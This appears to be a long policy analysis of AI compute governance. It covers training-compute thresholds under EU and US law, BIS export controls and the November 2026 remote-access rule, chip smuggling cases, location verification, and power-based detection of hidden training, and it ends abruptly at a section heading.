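By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models whose training compute probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. It gave no compute estimate for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. These are reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on each problem.

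Electricity use can show how much computing a site could do, but not which model it trained. OpenAI's site in Abilene could run about 940,000 H100s if all its power went to the chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in about three days. A regulator could therefore use buildings and power contracts to identify every company able to cross the threshold, but would need the companies' records to learn which models had crossed it.

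### How well compute tracks ability

Training compute and ability are clearly related. Erben and colleagues found that, across 231 language models, larger training runs generally made a model better at predicting the next token. The relationship is much weaker for any particular skill, and it changes over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured that shift in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Using tests of models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes

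8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

A model that needed 10^26 operations to train would need only 10^25 a little over two years later. Estimates of this delay range from about 17 to 47 months, and the pace may have changed since 2023. Still, the models that reach a fixed threshold become more capable each year, and the threshold misses models that would once have counted as advanced.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 4 × 10^24 with reinforcement learning, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes exceeded 10^25. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini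 matched o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini is probably below 10^25.

A model can also acquire ability from a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. DeepSeek tried two ways of improving Qwen-32B, an open model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. The model scored 47.0 per cent on the same competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The second method used a tiny fraction of the compute that went into Qwen-32B's original training. Under the EU's rules, the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the total for the model that learns from it.

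Results like these can exaggerate how much a small model has gained, because developers often aim such training at the subject of the test. Erben and colleagues describe models with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45 to 68 per cent on school mathematics problems with about 2 per cent more compute. They add that small models seem to be less flexible than larger ones across fields. That limitation offers little reassurance when a law addresses one narrow danger, such as help with a pathogen, because developers could aim the training at that subject.

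Training thresholds also leave out the computing a model does when it is used. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's threshold with Biden's order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes a duty based on this computing. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that a developer can therefore keep a training run below the threshold, let the model reason at length in use, and reach frontier-level ability without the extra scrutiny. It also argues that safety tests run with a fixed amount of computing go out of date when users can buy more, and that hidden reasoning makes a model hard to audit.

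The 400-billion-parameter model in the example needs about 4 × 10^19 operations to write 50 million tokens, the larger budget in AISI's hacking tests. That is roughly a millionth of the compute used to train it, too small a difference to matter under any plausible training threshold.

Adding the compute used to run a model to the total would not solve the problem, because the total would then mostly measure the model's popularity. If people used the example model a billion times a day and it wrote 1,000 tokens each time, running it for 45 days would take as much compute as training it did. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks the Act's reference to compute used for "training" would have to be read quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use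 may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

### A filter that can be corrected

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. Such a filter can misclassify many models and still be useful if somebody can correct the errors.

The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations can present evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, must keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers the case, and cannot cite its safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. SB 53 has no such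 procedure, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations remains outside the law until the legislature changes the definition.

Officials can designate a model only if they notice it. DeepSeek-R1 was easy to notice because its developer published it, but a small model used only inside a company might not be.

Updating the threshold is difficult because there are reasons to move it in either direction. As training becomes more efficient, models need less compute to reach the same abilities, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering them. But the number of large models is also growing, and a regulator can examine only so many, which is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI concludes from its projections that regulators using a compute rule must either handle a large number of models or increase the threshold over time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's figure to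 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI had given a compute figure by mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have been above that threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants early warning of new abilities should raise it as the largest models grow. A regulator who thinks a particular ability is dangerous should lower it, because the ability doesn't become safer when more developers can afford it. Erben and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would suit early warning, but one developer's legal duties would then depend on an estimate of another's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25, and the presumption would no longer have covered the 400-billion-parameter example.

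The EU has been slow to update the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change despite requests from experts and EU governments. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September. The argument that updating the threshold can correct its errors is sound, but it assumes that the regulator will do so.

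### What else could trigger the duties

Legislators could use a trigger other than training compute. The three state laws already add one by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The alternatives differ in how easily an outsider can check them and in whom they miss.

| Trigger | How an outsider could check it | When it is known | What it tends to miss |
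|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Design details and chip logs | Before training | Efficient training, distillation, long reasoning at use |
| Revenue | Audited accounts | After the financial year | A well-funded laboratory with little to sell |
| Spending on AI research | Accounts, and a ruling on what counts as AI research | From budgets, during the year | Small groups that modify a published model |
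| Number of users | The company's usage records | After release | Models used only inside the company |
| Measured capability | Repeating the tests | After training | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |

Revenue is the easiest measure to verify, since auditors and tax authorities already check it, but it is a poor guide to danger. The number of users has a stronger basis in EU law, which counts a model's reach as part of systemic risk. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission's research centre that proposes reach as an additional indicator.

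Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several benchmarks into a single measure to identify the most advanced models. Anyone with access to a model could repeat the tests, but a low score might reflect weak testing. McFadyen and colleagues note that even a score that has stopped rising may only reflect a limit on time or the number of steps. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

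One proposal would regulate companies instead of models, starting with any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and the law would not cover small firms. The duties could also cover risks that are not tied to a single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. A company could not avoid regulation by training a more efficient model unless its whole research budget fell below the threshold.

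A threshold based on research spending would still pose accounting problems. Officials would have to decide whether a chip that serves customers by day and runs experiments by night counts as a research expense. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition of AI research also refers to abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", which is no easier to define than training compute. But a company spending several billion dollars would exceed the threshold under almost any definition, and it would struggle to hide the spending from its auditors and investors. American companies also have a reason to declare research spending, because it can earn them a tax credit.

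Research spending therefore looks like the best test of which companies the law should cover. Compute is still useful for choosing which of their models to examine first, but neither measure would catch a small group that retrains a downloaded model.

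## Chips and export licences

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may export and to whom. Its rules also cover chips, including Nvidia's, that factories in Taiwan make with American technology.

### Which chips need a licence

BIS classifies a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each step counts twice because it combines a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 can do just under 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832.

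According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

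A laboratory can measure all this, but chip designers can design chips that fall outside the rule. The first version, in October 2022, covered only chips that could also exchange data with each other very quickly. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the base model for R1. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model is generating answers. Officials had verified the specifications of both chips correctly, but the chips were still more useful than officials had intended.

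The current policy for China includes a limit on memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, both fall within these limits. For more powerful chips, BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.

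### From application to delivery

An exporter applying under the January policy must satisfy BIS on several conditions, some of which are much easier to check than others. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists the main ones, and Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes the testing and the lists of remote users.

| What the exporter must show | Evidence BIS can examine | What stays in doubt |
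|---|---|---|
| The chip is below the limits | Tests of every shipment by an American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal | Very little |
| American customers will not wait longer for chips | Sales figures and order books | What the factory would have made without the Chinese order |
| The recipient has sufficient security procedures | The recipient's documents | Whether its staff follow them |
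| Who will use the chips remotely | A list of intended users | Users who arrive later or hide behind another company |

The laboratory can settle the first point because it has the chip, but for the others BIS relies heavily on written statements from the buyer and seller.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records for this policy. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and that BIS had approved 879,868 by May 11, in 21 applications. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, account for almost a third of the approved chips.

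Nvidia's applications also named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called both "fake companies", and New York Times reporters found empty offices at their addresses. BIS had cleared Maginfra to receive H200s, according to a Reuters report that Forkast cites. An empty office is about the easiest warning sign to check, and somebody could have looked before BIS approved the sale. It doesn't prove smuggling, though, since a reseller may not need much space.

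The number of approvals is a poor measure of how many chips China received. Several of the largest orders appear in the records as approved but "not shipped" (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few shipments" had taken place (South China Morning Post). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

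### After the chips arrive

BIS can send officials to see whether a buyer still has its chips, though in China they need the government's agreement. The check itself need not be onerous. Suppose a data centre bought 10,000 chips and has secretly resold 1,000. An inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 30 are still there is

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04,

so she has about a 96 per cent chance of discovering that something is wrong. The owner might try to fool her with counterfeit labels or dummy servers, but she can have each chip run a test. Visits work well for chips because a chip can be in only one place at a time.

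BIS has also extended the licence requirement to countries from which it thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among approved companies. In the other five countries, US-headquartered recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

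The reports record a sale, and nobody has to update them if the chips later move. They would be more useful alongside an independent count. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Nvidia's reports showed 50,000 chips going to Malaysia and data centres there declared 40,000, US and Malaysian officials would know to look for the other 10,000.

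### Renting the computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose rapidly among importers of advanced chips as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. Many companies thought this was legal. BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power, which it considered a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

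The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on the practice, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS takes comments, until January 19, 2027.

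An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in any of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Dividing by the TPP of an H100 gives

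12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough. To convert the limit into training compute, divide it by 16 bits, which gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40 per cent utilisation, a year's work comes to

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is almost exactly the EU's threshold of 10^25, though there is no sign that BIS chose it for that reason. A company renting just under the limit could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, but would need nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The limit makes it impractical to train the largest models on rented foreign chips, but still allows a good deal of other work.

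A provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if a network lets them share resources, balance work and replicate data as one system. The rule doesn't seem to stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Chips scattered like this are poorly suited to one large training run, which requires constant data exchange between chips, but they would be adequate for running finished models or many small experiments.

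### What an exporter is supposed to know

In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. BIS expects the exporter to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including checks on whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

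That presumption is the rule's best feature for verification. A supplier normally has good reason not to ask an awkward question, because the answer might lose it a sale, but under this rule it can also lose the sale by failing to get an answer.

The presumption helps much less if the data centre gives a false answer. BIS also interprets "for" broadly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers outside the listed countries that train models for, or provide models to, companies inside them. Suppose a Singapore start-up with Singaporean owners rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model under a contract with a firm in Shanghai. The data centre's ownership checks would not reveal the Shanghai firm's involvement. Nvidia, which sold the chips to the data centre, would have to learn about a contract to which neither it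 nor the data centre is a party.

### From an object to a use

The November rule depends on how a chip is used, which is harder to check than where it is. That difficulty had earlier pushed American officials towards controlling whole classes of chip. A chip has a serial number and has to be physically transported from Johor to Shenzhen, whereas a data centre can change tenants in an afternoon. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, and the data centre then needs BIS's authorisation even though it has shipped nothing. No customs check takes place at that point. Exporters without a licence must now warn recipients of this duty when they ship, but BIS doesn't learn from the warning who the next tenant is.

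Electricity use won't reveal the tenant either. The 758 H100s fill 95 servers, which draw about 1 megawatt before cooling. In 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A tenant at the new limit would account for about 1 per cent of the computing load at a 100-megawatt site.

BIS says an older restriction also applies. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for" a company based in China, and BIS now says this always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rental is below the limit of 758, but the older restriction applies because the tenant uses 60 per cent of the site. If the same tenant rents 700 chips in a data centre of 2,000, neither the limit nor the older restriction applies. Tom's Hardware's *New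 US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia has to rely on the operators to calculate that share.

Two exceptions weaken the rule further. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Virginia, because the chips have not left the United States. It also exempts computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show to users. The operator has to file information with BIS, but could still use the same chips to train a language model at other times.

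BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate the renting of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. A foreign data centre accused of breaking the rule could raise that in its defence. Foreign data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

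### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year. Their central estimate of 140,000 chips, enough for about 185 data centres at the new rental limit, is very uncertain, and the true number could be a tenth of that estimate.

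Court cases provide firmer figures, but they cover far fewer chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors said that people in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and misdescribed the goods in shipping papers. Assuming a price of roughly $30,000 a chip, which is a guess, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for one year.

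The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to confirm suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed runs data centres from Singapore and was a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether it had helped to smuggle restricted chips to China. The New York Times reported that their investigation continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. The listing stops lawful sales to Megaspeed, but it does not establish how many chips reached China or who sent them. In testimony on December 1, Nvidia's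 chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

Even what counts as evasion has been unclear. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours strict controls, says the Commerce Department later acknowledged that the decision had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year. But BIS said in guidance of May 31, 2026 that the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been in force since 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license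 requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The two accounts conflict on whether selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence was legal during that period.

The penalties look large enough to deter an established company. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. If a dealer made a hypothetical $20 million profit by diverting $100 million worth of chips, the fine could reach $200 million, so diversion would lose money on average if the chance of that fine were more than one in ten. But BIS has to detect the diversion first, and it may then be unable to collect the fine because a shell company may have nothing to seize.

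### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification could make detection much cheaper. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within t seconds puts the chip no farther away than

d = c × t / 2,

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, so if the whole route is fibre the distance is at most about 1,000 kilometres. A careful checker would still use 1,500, since somebody trying to cheat could send part of the signal by radio.

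Singapore is more than 1,900 kilometres from Hainan and the Chinese mainland, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in either place. The same reply time to a server in Bangkok doesn't rule out the mainland, because the southern tip of Yunnan is only about 830 kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds would, because it limits the distance to 750 kilometres. Using servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

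Delays such as network congestion can only make a chip look farther away than it is. An honest owner may therefore have to repeat the test, but a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a server in Singapore as fast as a chip near the server could. To fake the result, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer near the server. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key, as well as on the speed of light.

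A good reply also shows only where the chip was at that moment. When a chip stops replying, it may have broken, lost its connection or gone to a buyer in China, and somebody has to visit to find out which. Location does not show who is using the chip either. A server in Johor can answer in a millisecond while it trains a model for a customer in Beijing. Location verification would help BIS enforce its older controls on where chips go, but would do almost nothing to help it enforce the November rule on who rents them. Enforcing that rule requires a way to check what the chips are computing, or at least who the customer is.

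An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Then, on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for audits by the American government. The announcement makes it hard to maintain that tracking can't be done at all. But tracking a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than tracking those of an owner who wants to sell them to a smuggler, and the industry was right that nobody had shown tracking to work at scale in the second case.

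Nvidia has also raised a security objection. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that hidden controls in chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a signed reply, which gives the server no power over the chip. Any added function can have bugs, so the design should be open to outside inspection.

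Tracking could also reduce sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged tracking and shutdown risks in the H20 chip, when American politicians were still only proposing such features. Buyers who need the most powerful chips have few alternatives now, but they will have more if other suppliers catch up.

### Three bills in the defence package

As of December 5, 2026, none of the three main chip bills had become law. All three were cleared to join the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, after Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had to agree, approved them on December 3, Eastland reports. Congress still has to pass the package and the president has to sign it. Passage looks likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman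 Todd Tiahrt opposed the additions as harmful to the American chip industry. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects President Trump to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military funding, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad that tracks their location or monitors inventory. Location tracking can produce evidence that an outsider can check, such as a signed and timed reply from the chip, but an inventory system might be little more than a spreadsheet kept by the owner, depending on what the department requires.

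Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act passed committee by 42 votes to 2 in January. According to Eastland, the bill would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the November draft as a permanent ban. An earlier version would also have given Congress 30 days to block individual licences. A flat ban on a class of chip is easier to enforce than case-by-case licensing, because an inspector who finds a Blackwell chip in China doesn't have to check the conditions of its licence. The bill also includes provisions against remote access to overseas data centres. If they pass, they could settle the doubt about BIS's authority, but they won't make tenants easier to monitor.

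The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on foreign companies' sales to China. Negotiators have softened the maintenance provision, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face a complete ban. These machines are probably the easiest things in the field to track because they are enormous, few companies make them, and the manufacturer's engineers must regularly service them and can see where they are.

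### What the controls do to Chinese AI

The controls have probably left Chinese developers with much less computing power than they would otherwise have bought. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The applications for 3.4 million chips in about six months also suggest heavy demand, although sellers who expect BIS to cut their requests have a reason to inflate them.

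Chinese factories could not have met that demand. In a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved more than four times as many American chips for China. Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for smuggling in 2024 equals 70 per cent of Huawei's estimated maximum for 2025. The comparison is rough because the years and the chips differ, but it suggests that licensing and enforcement affected China's supply about as much as its own production did.

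It is harder to predict whether the controls will speed up that production. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market where it can grow and improve. FDD argues that selling H200s relieves the pressure on Chinese companies and gives them time to move to domestic chips. Both assume that Chinese companies will eventually switch, but they disagree about whether American sales delay the switch or help it happen. Customers and revenue do help a chipmaker, as Huang says, but if Huawei already sells everything it can make, more demand won't solve a shortage of advanced manufacturing equipment. In that case, sales of the machines matter more than sales of chips, and Chinese buyers still provide about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue.

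Scarcity can also push developers to use chips more efficiently, and the rental limit will become less effective as they do. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers will need about 2.8 times less after a year. To keep the same models out of reach, BIS would have to cut the limit from 758 H100s to about 270. That is 34 servers, which would fit in an ordinary office building and draw about a third of a megawatt.

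## Checking what chips are used for

Counting chips shows the most computing their owner could have done, but enforcing a rule about the work itself requires evidence of what the chips computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four parts: confirming that the owner produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says, that these have the properties the rule requires, that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will target whichever part is easiest to defeat, so excellent checks on three parts are of little use if the fourth is weak.

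Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Each layer would cover all four parts, so if one failed, the others would still cover them. The three that rely on people need no new technology, but their strength depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three need equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until research makes substantial progress.

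*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (engineers could build it without new science), needing research and development, and speculative. The table applies the paper's ratings to five ways of checking what chips do.

| Method | What the inspector gets | What it can establish | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and site visits | Serial numbers and entry to the building | The declared chips are there | Inspectors' time | Visits now; chip registry near-term |
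| Power monitoring | Sensor readings | Roughly what kind of work the chips do | Sensors, and following up false alarms | Coarse readings now; identifying AI work near-term |
| Attestation | A statement signed by the chip | Which software the chip ran | New or redesigned chips | Needs research |
| Re-running samples | A sealed log, training data and saved copies of the model | The sampled steps match the log | Slower training, and a cluster both sides trust | Needs research |
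| Cryptographic proofs | A proof computed by the developer | The developer did a stated calculation correctly | A great deal of extra computing | Needs research |

### Inventories and inspectors

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of the whole scheme. Governments would register every advanced chip at the factory and keep track of its owner. At random moments, each chip would record a hash of the part of the model in its memory. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code.) Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes. The owner would then have to produce training records that explained the hashes.

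Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, the job would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's computing power and falls in proportion to the size of the run, so if the world had ten times as many chips, 232 inspectors could still catch runs of 10^26 operations.

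That is affordable, but the estimate assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that the chips keep the records. Without the records, a visit shows only that a chip is present, much as timing the chip's reply to a server does.

### Reading the power supply

A sensor on the power cable can help distinguish training from other computing, although Koonin thinks training looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. Training takes about three times as much energy per token as running a finished model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that an operator can shift this energy use around or train less, but can't eliminate it and still train the model.

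In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip. Using these readings, a detector distinguished training from running finished models and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. Gargiulo then disguised training in four ways. For three of them, a detector hardened only against other disguises identified training at least 99 per cent of the time.

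Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. His detector learned what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so he didn't have to anticipate each way of disguising training. Using a sensor clamped to the power supply of one H200 chip, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, a gap this result begins to fill.

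One false alarm is too few to estimate the long-run rate reliably. But if every chip in a data centre of 100,000 raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as would happen in a large training run. Neither experiment tested this, because each used only one chip. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added training to that recording, the detector could fail to raise any alarm during hidden training.

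A compute threshold requires an inspector to know how much computing took place, which is harder to measure than the kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated an upper limit on the computing that could be hidden from a perfect power meter. Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, they put this limit at 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. When they assumed that the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

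If the 5.9 per cent figure also held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the owner could hide about 5 × 10^23 operations a day, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in 20 days. Power readings are therefore much better evidence that a chip is training than that a company has stayed below a limit.

Inspectors could learn more from the data that chips exchange. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing this traffic with the declared work, using network taps that both sides have examined. They list one problem as open: how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster did no undeclared work. Training methods that need less communication will make this harder. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

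### Statements signed by the chip

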